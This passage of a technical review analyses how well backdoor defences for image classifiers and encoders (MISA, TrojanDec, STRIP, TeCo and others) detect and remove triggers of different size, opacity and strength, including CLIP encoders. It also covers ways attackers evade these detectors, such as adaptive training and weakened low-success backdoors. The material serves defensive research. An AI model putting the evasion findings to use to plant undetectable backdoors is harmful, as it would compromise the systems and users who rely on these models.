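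where $F^y$ is the network's output for that label. As $u$ goes from 0 to 1, the black picture gradually turns into the real one, and the integral adds up the pixel's effect along the way. The experiments use DeepSHAP, another attribution method.

MISA then works in three steps:

1. A classifier trained only on attribution maps from clean pictures checks whether the new map looks unusual.
2. If it does, MISA cuts out the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
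3. It pastes these pixels into 100 clean pictures. If at least half of them change to the predicted label, MISA reports a trigger.

The last step is necessary because the classifier alone flags about 70% of clean pictures.

The cut-off in the second step becomes a problem for large triggers. Suppose the trigger covers a share $p$ of the pixels, each trigger pixel has attribution 1, and every other pixel has 0. The mean is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so MISA marks the trigger only if

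$$1 > p+2\sqrt{p(1-p)},\quad\text{which means}\quad p<0.2 .$$

When the trigger covers 10% of the image, the cut-off is 0.7 and MISA marks the whole trigger, but at 25% coverage the cut-off rises to 1.12 and MISA marks nothing. Real attributions are less even, so MISA may still mark some of the trigger. But Cantelli's inequality implies that at most a fifth of the values in any distribution can be two or more standard deviations above the mean. With one value per pixel, MISA can therefore mark at most 204 pixels of a 32×32 image, fewer than the 256 pixels in a 16×16 trigger.

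Kiourti and colleagues didn't test patches that large, but detection already declined at much smaller sizes. The figures below are the shares of triggered images that MISA detected, averaged over many networks.

| Trigger | Using pixels | Using intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 5×5 | 85.1% | 96.9% |
| 8×8 | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch at the bottom | 93.0% | 99.3% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
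| 9 to 16 scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Photo filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |

An 8×8 patch covers only 6.3% of a 32×32 picture. Position mattered at least as much as size, since a patch in the centre usually overlaps the object. The scattered pixels cover 2% of the picture or less, so the problem with them must be how widely they are spread.

Using intermediate layers improves detection of every kind of trigger, but raises false alarms on clean networks from 2.8% to 14.7%. It helps much less with cleaning. MISA can cut out a set of internal features and show that they carry the backdoor, but a photo filter has no corresponding set of pixels to paint over.

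Kiourti and colleagues also criticise Februus. In one example, keeping only the parts of the heatmap above 0.8 selected clean areas of the picture and missed the main part of the trigger. When they used Grad-CAM in their own method on one GTSRB network, the method detected 70.7% of triggered pictures, compared with 100% for MISA. Doan and colleagues, by contrast, call Grad-CAM insensitive to a trigger's size and location.

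These findings are compatible because Februus can stop the attack by removing just enough of the trigger to stop it working, while MISA needs a piece that still works when pasted into other pictures. A rough map can therefore be good enough for Februus but not for MISA. Neither test shows that Grad-CAM finds the trigger's full outline.

### Testing attribution with perfect repainting

Doan and colleagues' large-trigger experiment combines errors in locating the trigger with errors in repainting. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) separate them in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They train backdoored networks with known triggers and apply nine attribution methods to the triggered pictures. For each method, they replace the highest-attribution pixels with the same pixels from the original clean picture, which no repainting network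 could improve on.

Even so, all nine methods were better at lowering the network's score for the target label than at restoring its score for the true one. Since the replacement pixels were perfect, the remaining gap must come from which pixels the methods selected. They found the parts of the trigger that mattered most for the target label, but the parts they missed still made the object harder to recognise. These results are changes in scores, not final labels, so they don't translate directly into a poisoned accuracy.

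Yang and colleagues also measured trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that a method places among its highest-ranked pixels. They expected more visible triggers to be easier to locate, and trained separate networks on watermarks with opacities from 0.1 to 1. The attack worked on at least 98.7% of pictures at every opacity, but recall did not rise with opacity. They suggest that a network needs little adjustment to learn a conspicuous trigger, so the trigger draws less attention inside the network, but their experiments don't test this.

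A bold watermark is therefore no easier for a defender to map than a faint one. But the benchmark varies only the watermark's opacity, not how much of the image it covers, so it doesn't show how recall changes as a trigger grows.

Methods that assign values to single pixels generally located the trigger better than Grad-CAM and a related method, which both use coarse maps. Two methods that average over many altered copies of the picture located it best. Replacing Grad-CAM in Februus might therefore improve its masks, but it would take more computing time. The defender would still have to decide how many of the top-ranked pixels to remove, which depends on the unknown size of the trigger.

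### Hiding parts of the picture

Occlusion tests the network's behaviour directly, without needing its gradients or internal features. NEO (2019) hides regions of the image and treats a changed prediction as a sign of a possible trigger, according to *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (2024). Kiourti and colleagues point out that NEO assumes the trigger is a compact patch, which it then blocks.

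*TrojanZoo* tested NEO at a false-positive rate of 5% and found that it detected fewer than 30% of triggered pictures for most attacks. It did best, at 64%, on an attack that adds a separate module to the network. This module has to recognise the trigger precisely, so covering a small part of the trigger breaks the attack. NEO detected 6×6 triggers more often than 3×3 ones, so a larger trigger can be easier to find by occlusion. But 6×6 pixels are only 3.5% of a 32×32 picture, and the result is little evidence of how NEO would perform on a trigger larger than the area it covers.

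*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) presents a more developed version of the idea. It defends an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features on which other people build their own classifiers. An attacker can train the encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets features similar to those of a chosen object, and every classifier built on the encoder inherits the backdoor. The defender can only send pictures to the encoder and read the features it returns, and has no clean pictures for comparison.

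TrojanDec slides a square mask across the picture, one pixel at a time. On a 32×32 picture, a 15×15 mask has 18 possible positions in each direction, or 324 in total. Each mask contains random pixel values so that an attacker can't design a trigger to match it. TrojanDec then computes the cosine similarity between the feature vector of each masked picture and that of the original. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

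Most masks barely change the features of a clean picture, so the 324 similarities form one group. They should form two groups on a triggered picture, because similarity drops sharply when a mask breaks the trigger and stays high when a mask misses it. In an example from Liu, Wang and Jia, most similarities were below 0.7 when the mask hid at least a quarter of the trigger, and most of the others were above 0.9.

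To count the groups, TrojanDec uses the gap statistic. It divides the similarities into $K$ clusters and measures the spread $W_K$ within them. It does the same for $B$ sets of random, evenly distributed numbers, which give spreads $W^*_{K,b}$, and computes

$$G(K)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^*_{K,b}-\log W_K .$$

A high value means that the similarities are more tightly clustered than random numbers would be. TrojanDec accepts one cluster, and classifies the image as clean, if $G(1)\ge G(2)-s_2$, where $s_2$ allows for random variation. Otherwise it reports a trigger.

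For a picture with a trigger, TrojanDec picks the mask that produced the lowest similarity and repaints the area under it with a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a plausible picture appears. If $v$ is 1 at the visible pixels and 0 under the mask, $x'$ is the triggered picture and $g$ is the model's current guess, each step corrects the guess to

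$$v\odot x'+(1-v)\odot g .$$

The model generates only the pixels under the mask, based on the pixels around them, so any part of the trigger outside the mask stays in the image.

### A 16×16 trigger under a 15×15 mask

In the standard experiments, the trigger measures 10×10 pixels and fits under the mask. Liu, Wang and Jia also tested a 16×16 trigger, which covers 25% of the picture. The mask can hide at most 15 × 15 = 225 of the trigger's 256 pixels. At least 31 pixels, or 12%, stay visible, and when the mask is best placed they form a thin L along two edges of the trigger.

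This doesn't prevent detection. If hiding a quarter of the trigger is enough, a mask only has to cover 64 of the trigger's pixels. When the trigger is in a corner of the image, 115 of the 324 masks cover that many and 209 don't, which should produce two clear groups. The test used classifiers for everyday objects (STL10), house numbers (SVHN) and satellite pictures (EuroSAT).

| Dataset | Missed triggers, 10×10 | Missed triggers, 16×16 | ASR after cleaning, 10×10 | ASR after cleaning, 16×16 |
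|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.40% | 1.03% | 1.43% | 4.39% |
| SVHN | 0.00% | 1.56% | 18.86% | 18.25% |
| EuroSAT | 1.12% | 4.44% | 1.13% | 13.44% |

The SVHN success rates are hard to interpret because a classifier built on a clean encoder already gives the target label to 23.44% of these pictures.

On EuroSAT, the pictures in which TrojanDec missed the trigger could explain almost all of the remaining attack success when the trigger was small. When it was large, they could explain at most 4.44 of the 13.44 percentage points. So in at least 9% of pictures with the large trigger, TrojanDec detected the trigger and repainted part of the picture, but the classifier still chose the target label. Ordinary mistakes can't account for all of these, since a classifier built on a clean encoder gives that label to only 3.52% of pictures.

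The visible edge of the trigger is one possible cause, and the choice of mask is another. Once a mask hides enough of the trigger to stop it working, the features depend mainly on what else the mask hides. The mask with the lowest similarity may therefore be one that covers an important part of the object and only half of the trigger.

### Masks that are too large

A bigger mask would cover the whole trigger, but it can make detection fail. To detect a trigger, TrojanDec needs some masks to leave it working. If every mask breaks the trigger, the similarities are all low and form one group, so TrojanDec treats the image as clean. Liu, Wang and Jia found consistently good results with masks less than 17 pixels wide, but with large masks, more triggers were missed and more attacks succeeded.

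The problem is worst for a trigger in the centre. Take a picture $n$ pixels wide, a square trigger of width $w$ in its middle, and a mask of width $k$. The mask hides least of the trigger when it sits in a corner of the picture, where the two overlap by $k-(n-w)/2$ pixels in each direction. To hide less than a quarter of the trigger, this overlap has to be smaller than $w/2$. The condition simplifies to

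$$k<\frac n2 .$$

To hide the whole trigger before repainting, the mask also needs $k\ge w$. Both conditions can hold only if $w<n/2$, meaning the trigger covers less than 25% of the picture. If the one-quarter rule holds, no single mask size can both reveal and fully remove a larger square trigger in the centre. Using a small mask for detection and a larger one for repainting would avoid the conflict, but the larger mask would also erase more of the object.

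The 16×16 trigger is exactly at this limit. If it were in the centre of the image, 304 of the 324 masks would hide at least a quarter of it and the other 20 would hide nearly that much, so two distinct groups seem unlikely. Liu, Wang and Jia don't report where they placed the large trigger, so their low rate of missed triggers may not apply to one in the centre. The one-quarter figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a single example and not from the 16×16 test.

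TrojanDec's experiments with CLIP, a widely used encoder from OpenAI, show how restrictive this can be. The pictures are 224×224 pixels and the masks are 150×150, apparently moved 10 pixels at a time. Each mask covers 45% of the picture, and all of them hide the same central square of 80×80 pixels. TrojanDec detected about 99% or more of the triggers in this test, but it should miss a trigger entirely inside that square, because no mask would leave it visible.

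A trigger that covers the whole picture causes the opposite problem, because the mask may hide too little of it to break the backdoor. A 15×15 mask hides only 22% of a 32×32 picture. TrojanDec assumes the trigger is a patch, and Liu, Wang and Jia set the Blended attack aside because it worked poorly on encoders. But Blended reached a 100% success rate on EuroSAT, and they don't report how TrojanDec performed against it there.

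### The missing poisoned accuracy

None of these TrojanDec results measures how often a triggered picture gets its true label back. Liu, Wang and Jia report both attack success and accuracy, but they measure accuracy on clean pictures. TrojanDec repaints almost none of these, so the repainting hardly affects accuracy. With the 16×16 trigger on STL10, for example, accuracy fell only from 74.00% to 73.53%.

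One comparison in the appendix may include triggered pictures. In it, repainting raised accuracy from 65.71% to 73.15% on STL10 and from 37.84% to 60.23% on SVHN. The higher figures match the clean accuracies in the main results, which suggests that the pictures were clean. But TrojanDec flags only about 1% of clean pictures on STL10 and 0.1% on SVHN, and repainting so few could not raise accuracy by 7 or 22 points. Either the lower figures come from triggered pictures, or the comparison masks every picture. In both cases, the comparison uses the standard setup, not the 16×16 trigger.

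On the 10×10 trigger, TrojanDec left a lower attack success rate than Februus on all three datasets, for instance 1.13% against 8.67% on EuroSAT. But this comparison also defines accuracy on clean images only, so it doesn't show how often either defence recovers the true label of a triggered image. Later cleaning methods, including some that repaint with masked autoencoders, do report accuracy on triggered images. Even with a perfectly placed mask, a defence would still depend on how well the hidden pixels can be inferred from the visible ones.

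## Why can a large trigger be detected without being located?

TrojanDec slides a mask across the image, so its success depends on the mask's size relative to the trigger's. Other input detectors disturb the whole image and check how the network's output changes. They score each image without producing a mask, so they don't need to assume that the trigger is compact.

These detectors rely on the fact that a trigger has to override whatever else the picture shows. If a defender blends a clean picture of a ship with a picture of a cat, the network's confidence in the label "ship" should fall. But if the ship picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the network should keep outputting the target label. The defender then knows that something in the picture controls the label, but not where it is.

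### STRIP

Gao and colleagues introduced STRIP in 2019, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It checks a suspicious picture in four steps:

1. Blend the picture with each of $N$ clean pictures from different classes.
2. Record the probability $p_{n,i}$ that the network gives to each label $i$ for each blend $n$.
3. Compute the entropy of each set of probabilities and take the average.
4. Report a trigger if the average is below a cut-off, which the defender sets using clean pictures.

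The average entropy is

$$\bar H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

Entropy is 0 when the network is certain of one label. With ten labels, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when all of them are equally likely.

In an invented example, a network has ten labels, and the attacker's target is "truck". When a triggered picture is blended with an overlay, the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine labels 0.01, so the entropy is 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 bits. When a clean picture is blended with the same overlay, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for four labels and 0.05 for each of the other six, so the entropy is 2.95 bits.

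STRIP uses many blends because a single one can mislead. Suppose every blend gives one of these two results. If the trigger survives in 90 of 100 blends, the average entropy is 0.94 bits. If a clean picture gives the peaked result in 20 of 100 blends, its average is 2.50 bits, so a cut-off of 1.5 bits separates the two pictures. But if the trigger survives in only half the blends, the average rises to 1.83 bits and STRIP misses it. With this cut-off, the trigger has to survive in at least 66 of the 100 blends.

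### Faint triggers in blended pictures

Blending weakens the trigger as well as the object. When two pictures are blended equally, a solid trigger contributes half the value of each pixel it covers, while a trigger with an opacity of 0.2 contributes only a tenth.

In *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested their own version of STRIP on faint triggers. One of their datasets was Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28×28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes.

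| Dataset | Trigger | Coverage | Opacity | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | four 1×10 strips | 5.1% | 0.15 | 63.40% | 32.60% |
| GTSRB | 4×4 square | 1.6% at 32×32 | 0.2 | 73.95% | 11.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4×4 square | 1.6% | 0.5 | 96.32% | 10.43% |

In these tests, STRIP's detection rate rose with the trigger's opacity rather than its coverage. The Fashion-MNIST trigger covers the most but is also the faintest, and STRIP caught the fewest pictures with it. The experiment doesn't isolate opacity, because the datasets and networks differ too. Xue and colleagues were also comparing STRIP with their own method. However, their explanation that the overlay destroys a faint trigger fits how STRIP works.

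### Detection by adversarial perturbation

The method that Xue and colleagues propose disturbs the picture much less. It uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that changes the network's answer on most pictures. They compute this pattern $\eta$ from 300 clean pictures by looking for

$$\min_\eta \|\eta\|_\infty \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\eta)\neq f(x)\ \text{for the clean pictures } x ,$$

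where $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The detector adds $\eta$ to a suspicious picture and compares the network's answers with and without it. If the label changes, the detector treats the picture as clean. If the label stays the same, it reports a trigger and takes that label to be the attacker's target.

The perturbation should not be tailored to the suspicious picture, because tailoring weakens whatever supports the current label, which in a triggered picture is the trigger. The label then changes, and the detector wrongly classifies the picture as clean. With three methods that tailor the perturbation, detection fell to as low as 65.22%.

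With the universal perturbation, Xue and colleagues tested three trigger sizes on each dataset:

| Dataset | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1×4: 99.65% | 1×6: 99.67% | 1×8: 99.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2: 99.07% | 4×4: 99.70% | 6×6: 99.75% |
| GTSRB | 2×2: 98.25% | 4×4: 99.07% | 6×6: 99.60% |

Detection rises slightly with trigger size on every dataset. But the 6×6 square covers only 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so we can infer little from these results about a patch that covers a quarter of it. Opacity also made little difference across the tested range of 0.2 to 0.5, where the detector caught from 95.40% to 99.96% of triggered pictures.

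The false-positive rates were 9.34% on Fashion-MNIST, 10.18% on CIFAR-10 and 1.15% on GTSRB. Xue and colleagues don't report separate rates for each trigger size.

These rates may arise because the easiest way to change most of a backdoored network's answers is to add a pattern that pushes every picture towards the target label. Triggered pictures would keep their label, but so would clean pictures of the target class. That class makes up a tenth of the test pictures in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and usually a much smaller share in GTSRB, which has 43 classes. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't break down the false alarms by class. If it is right, the detector would reject nearly every clean picture of the target class, even with an overall false-positive rate of only 10%.

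### TeCo and uneven robustness

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a detector based on how a backdoored network responds to pictures corrupted with noise, blur and other common kinds of damage. The network's accuracy on pictures without the trigger fell at a similar rate under most kinds of corruption, but the trigger kept working well under some kinds and failed quickly under others.

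TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to the suspicious picture, each at severities from 1 to 5. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and a high score indicates a trigger.

For example, if a clean picture changes label at severity 3 under eight kinds of corruption and at severity 4 under the other seven, its score is 0.50. If a triggered picture keeps its label at every severity under eight kinds and loses it at severity 1 under the other seven, its score is 2.49. TeCo needs only the network's final label, whereas STRIP also needs the probabilities and some clean pictures. However, TeCo requires up to 75 extra predictions for each picture.

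Liu and colleagues compared TeCo with STRIP using AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures below are averages over ten combinations of dataset and network, or eight for the low-frequency trigger.

| Trigger | What it changes | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small patch | 0.86 | 0.91 |
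| Blended | the whole picture, always with the same pattern | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Low-frequency | the whole picture, always with the same pattern | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| WaNet | the whole picture, by warping it | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Input-aware | a different pattern for each picture | 0.42 | 0.92 |

STRIP detects the two fixed patterns that cover the whole picture about as well as the small patch, or better. It does badly when the trigger's effect depends on the picture, probably because an overlay breaks the match between the trigger and the picture it was made for, so the network no longer recognises the trigger. For input-aware triggers, the average is below 0.5, so STRIP usually gave triggered pictures a higher entropy than clean ones.

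TeCo performs more evenly, but AUROC overstates how practical it is, because a defender has to choose a cut-off and AUROC is calculated without choosing one. When Liu and colleagues used a cut-off of 1 everywhere, TeCo classified about 79% of pictures correctly.

An attacker can also train a network so that triggered and clean pictures respond to corruption in the same way. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, this lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.58, but the network's clean accuracy fell from 92% to 51%, which any user would notice. With SSBA, a nearly invisible trigger that differs for each picture, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90% and the attack still worked on 92% of triggered pictures. The same approach failed on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at 0.91.

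### Why a larger trigger can be easier to detect

A rough calculation shows how size could help. Suppose that the trigger changes each of $k$ pixels by $\alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the opacity and $d$ is the difference in brightness between the trigger and the original pixel. The detector's disturbance adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. If the network adds up the evidence from all the trigger's pixels, the total signal is $k\alpha d$ and the total noise is $\sigma\sqrt{k}$, so

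$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}=\frac{\alpha d\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}.$$

The attacker can double this ratio by doubling the opacity or by covering four times as many pixels. For a solid 3×3 patch, $\alpha\sqrt{k}$ is 3, and for a solid 16×16 patch it is 16. For Blended, at an opacity of 0.2 on a 32×32 image, it is 6.4, close to the 6 of a solid 6×6 patch. This helps explain how STRIP can detect an overlay that a person would barely notice.

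The formula overstates the benefit of size for two reasons. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so an overlay's noise doesn't average out as well as independent noise would. The network may also respond to only part of the trigger, as the small substitute patterns for the VGG-Face networks suggest, and any pixels it ignores don't make the trigger more robust.

A large trigger also helps STRIP by hiding more of the object, which leaves fewer features that could shift the network's prediction away from the target label.

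TeCo may miss a trigger that is very robust to corruption. If a solid patch covers half the picture, the target label may survive every kind of corruption at every severity. TeCo then records 6 for all 15 kinds of corruption, so the standard deviation is 0. It would classify the picture as clean, although STRIP would detect the trigger unusually easily. The TeCo comparison above varies the kind of trigger but not its size, so it doesn't show whether this happens in practice.

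### Checkerboard: full coverage and poor detection

A trigger that covers more of a picture isn't necessarily easier to detect. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a trigger that makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker. It changes practically 100% of the pixels, missing only fully white ones it would lighten and fully black ones it would darken. But it changes each pixel very little, by at most 10/255 of the brightness range (3.9%) on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 (6.3%) on IN-100, a set of 224×224-pixel pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. The trigger worked on 95.72% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 83.76% of IN-100 pictures.

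Two of the 19 defences that Yang and colleagues tried check individual pictures for a trigger while the network is in use. IBD-PSC resembles STRIP but disturbs the network instead of the picture. It amplifies some of the network's internal layers and reports a trigger if the network's confidence in its original answer stays high. FREAK changes the strength of the picture's frequencies and measures how the network's highest score changes.

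| Detector | Dataset | Triggered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBD-PSC | CIFAR-10 | 2.7% | 5.15% |
| IBD-PSC | IN-100 | 1.5% | 1.98% |
| FREAK | CIFAR-10 | 49.05% | 13.86% |
| FREAK | IN-100 | 30.08% | 6.79% |

IBD-PSC flagged clean pictures more often than triggered ones. Under its disturbance, the network's confidence in the target label fell in much the same way as its confidence in an ordinary correct label. So although the attack works on nearly every CIFAR-10 picture, the resulting predictions are not unusually stable. FREAK does better, but it still misses at least half of the triggered pictures, even though it was designed for high-frequency triggers like this one. Yang and colleagues blame the pattern's low amplitude.

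The trigger's coverage contributes to one of the failures. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small masks, gave the two networks anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12, too low to flag either.

Simple image processing was more effective than most of the specialised defences. On CIFAR-10, a moderate Gaussian blur cut the attack success rate to 0.67% and left clean accuracy at 93.08%. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 85 cut the success rate to 0.64%. However, a coarser checkerboard of 2×2-pixel blocks still worked on 70.84% of pictures after the same blur, even though it had the same coverage and amplitude as the original. The attacker also poisoned more training pictures for the coarser version.

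The 19 defences don't include STRIP or TeCo. STRIP would probably struggle, because the overlay's texture is much stronger than the trigger. TeCo might do better, because its corruptions include blur and JPEG compression, which should change the label even at low severity, while the trigger may survive brightness changes at higher severity. TeCo is designed to detect this kind of uneven robustness, but its performance here would need testing.

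### The same trigger with a weaker effect

In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) start with ordinary backdoored networks and weaken the association between the trigger and the target label until the trigger works on only a small share of pictures. The trigger's size, opacity and pattern stay the same, so none of these can explain a difference in detection.

STRIP detected the backdoor in the original network and missed it in the weakened one, for both a patch and a Blended trigger. Triggered pictures had clearly lower entropy than clean pictures in the original networks, but the two groups overlapped in the weakened ones. When Riaz and Yu gradually strengthened the disturbance, the weakened trigger stopped working much sooner than the original one, which explains why the entropy rose. They report entropy distributions for STRIP but no detection rates, so it isn't clear how weak a backdoor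 must be before STRIP fails.

Model detectors failed too. FreeEagle, which looks for a label that dominates the network's internal responses, gave one original CIFAR-10 network a score of 2.511, above the cut-off of 1, but gave its weakened version only 0.219. DeBackdoor searches for a trigger and scores how well it works. Its best score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.16, close to the 0.11 it gave a clean network. Neural Cleanse also missed the weakened backdoors, including those with a small patch, so a small trigger doesn't guarantee detection.

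A weakened trigger leaves most pictures with their normal label, and STRIP does no harm by letting those through. Users need it to catch the few triggered pictures that do receive the target label, but the published distributions don't appear to separate these from the rest. Riaz and Yu argue that these few are enough for an attacker, who can keep a copy of the network and test pictures on it until one works.

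### Better predictors than area

The strength of the learned association has the best evidence, because Riaz and Yu varied it while keeping the trigger fixed. Attack success rate is an imperfect measure of that strength, since Checkerboard succeeds on almost every undisturbed CIFAR-10 picture but fails after a moderate blur. For a detector like STRIP, a more useful measure is how often the trigger still works after the picture is disturbed.

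How consistent a trigger is from picture to picture also predicts STRIP's performance better than how much of the picture it covers. Blended, the low-frequency trigger and WaNet all affect the whole picture, yet STRIP's average AUROC ranges from 0.53 for WaNet to 0.96 for the low-frequency trigger. Consistency matters much less for TeCo, which scores between 0.91 and 0.95 on all five triggers in the comparison.

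The argument that opacity matters is based more on how blending works than on an experiment that isolates its effect. The effect also depends on the detector, since with the small perturbation that Xue and colleagues use, triggers at an opacity of 0.2 were almost as easy to detect as those at 0.5.

None of these experiments varies only the trigger's area over a wide range. The closest evidence comes from TrojanDec, which missed at most 4.44% of triggers covering a quarter of the picture. High coverage therefore does not prevent detection by itself, but it is unclear how much extra coverage helps detection beyond the first few per cent of the picture.

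The VGG-Face watermark has most of the properties that favour STRIP, since it is fairly opaque, works reliably and looks the same in every picture. STRIP should therefore detect it if the thin strokes survive blending. The defender would then know that "A.J. Buckley" is probably the wrong label, but not whose face is in the photograph.

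## What limits label recovery when the trigger hides the object?

A defence can identify the person in a watermarked photograph only from what the trigger leaves visible of the face. If that evidence fits several people equally well, the defence has to guess. How much evidence survives depends mainly on which parts of the object the trigger covers and how opaque it is, so the number of covered pixels is a poor guide.

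### The best possible accuracy

Let $V$ be everything about the original picture that survives in the triggered one, and let $P(y\mid V)$ be the probability that the true label is $y$, given $V$. Whatever label a method chooses, its chance of being right on that picture is at most the largest of these probabilities. Averaged over all triggered pictures, this gives

$$\text{accuracy}\;\le\; E\Big[\max_y P(y\mid V)\Big].$$

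The Bayes classifier, which always picks the most probable label, reaches the limit. Nobody can build it for photographs because the exact probabilities are unknown.

In an invented example, a camera sees only three kinds of speed-limit sign. Half of the signs show 30, 30% show 50 and 20% show 80. A solid sticker hides the first digit in 40% of the pictures, whatever the sign. A perfect classifier is always right when the digit is visible, but when it is hidden, the best guess is always "30", which is right half the time. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. If the same sticker always landed on the rim of the sign, the limit would be 100%.

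Evidence from outside the picture can raise the limit. A second photograph from another angle might show the missing digit. Detecting the trigger can also help if the defender knows the target label. An attacker has no reason to stamp a picture that already shows the target class, so the defender can rule that label out. In a task with only two labels, this reveals the true label even if the trigger covers the whole picture. With ten equally likely labels and nothing visible, it raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 11.1%. For the 2,622 people in VGG-Face, it makes almost no difference.

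### What repainting can and cannot add

A repainting model fills the hidden area with something plausible. It draws on $V$, its training pictures and often random numbers, none of which contain new evidence about this object. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that the Bayes classifier for a processed picture can't be more accurate than the one for the original. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) gives the same result for any feature computed from a picture. The previous section's argument that no choice can beat the most probable label holds for any number of classes.

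Repainting a picture and then classifying it is just one more way of choosing a label from $V$, so the same limit applies.

Repainting can even be less accurate than always guessing the most common label. Suppose the hidden digit is a 3, a 5 or an 8 with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a diffusion model paints each digit with the same probability. If the classifier reads the painted digit correctly, its answer is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, compared with 0.5 for always answering "30". A defender could close most of this gap by repainting many times and taking the most common label. The painted digit also looks sharp, so the classifier may assign high confidence to a guess.

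Real classifiers fall short of the limit, so processing can help them. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes whose measurements form round clouds, with a classifier that estimates each class's average from training examples and assigns each new example to the nearer one. With 1,000 measurements per example, 10 training examples per class and well-separated classes (a signal-to-noise ratio of 4), their formula gives an error of about 30%. Reducing the measurements to 100, while keeping the direction in which the classes differ, cuts the error to about 10% because the estimated averages contain less noise. No processing could reduce it below 2.3%, the error of the Bayes classifier.

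A backdoored network's more obvious weakness is that it responds to the trigger. Painting over the trigger stops this response, even if the paint adds no information about the object. Turgeman and Tirer consider it trivial that processing helps when it makes test pictures more like the training pictures, and removing a trigger does this. Repainting can therefore raise accuracy on poisoned pictures from near zero towards the limit, but not above it.

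### Why opacity matters more than area

At a pixel that the trigger covers, the triggered value is $x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\delta$. If the defender knows the trigger pattern $\delta$ and the opacity $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is below 1, they can solve for the original:

$$x=\frac{x'-\alpha\delta}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the earlier example, a trigger pixel of 50 at opacity 0.7 changed a brightness of 200 to 95. The formula gives (95 − 35) / 0.3 = 200, so the defender recovers the original pixel without repainting.

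The result is not always exact because ordinary image files round brightness to a whole number from 0 to 255. An original of 201 would become 95.3, which the file also stores as 95. Rounding changes $x'$ by at most 0.5, and dividing by $1-\alpha$ magnifies this error.

| Opacity | Largest rounding error in the restored pixel | Brightness values the file can still distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | about 205 |
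| 0.5 | 1.0 | about 128 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | about 77 |
| 0.9 | 5 | about 26 |
| 0.99 | 50 | about 3 |
| 1 | cannot be restored | 1 |

At opacity 0.7, an error of 1.7 levels is too small for a person to notice. The formula is undefined at opacity 1 because it divides zero by zero.

Blended covers the whole picture at opacity 0.2, and a defender who knows the Hello Kitty image can restore almost everything. But a solid sticker over one digit may cover only 3% of the picture and destroy the only part that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign. The VGG-Face watermark is closer to Blended in this respect. It leaves about 93% of the pixels untouched, and if its opacity is 0.7, the covered pixels still contain a usable image of the face.

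In practice, several things make the inversion less accurate:

- **Compression.** If JPEG compression shifts a pixel by 5 levels, the restored value at opacity 0.7 is wrong by about 17.
- **Clipping.** A mixture of two valid brightness values is always valid, so clipping doesn't affect a pure overlay. It does affect triggers that add a fixed amount. If a checkerboard adds 16 levels, every original value from 239 to 255 ends up as 255.
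- **An unknown trigger.** At opacity 0.7, an error of 10 levels in $\delta$ causes an error of about 23 in the restored pixel. If the defender thinks the opacity is 0.6, the pixel of 200 comes back as 163.

A defender with many pictures containing the same trigger in the same place can estimate both the opacity $\alpha$ and $\delta$. Brightness at a given pixel varies from picture to picture, and the trigger multiplies this variation by $1-\alpha$. The defender can therefore estimate the opacity by comparing the variation in triggered and clean pictures, then estimate $\delta$ by comparing their average brightness. If brightness in clean pictures has a standard deviation of 60, an opacity of 0.7 reduces it to 18. The average of 100 triggered pictures is then uncertain by about 1.8 levels and the restored pixel by about 6, before counting any error in the estimated opacity. A detector such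 as STRIP could supply the pictures. The approach fails if the trigger moves or changes, and it can't help with a solid object in front of the camera because the object's opacity is 1.

### Splitting poisoned accuracy into its causes

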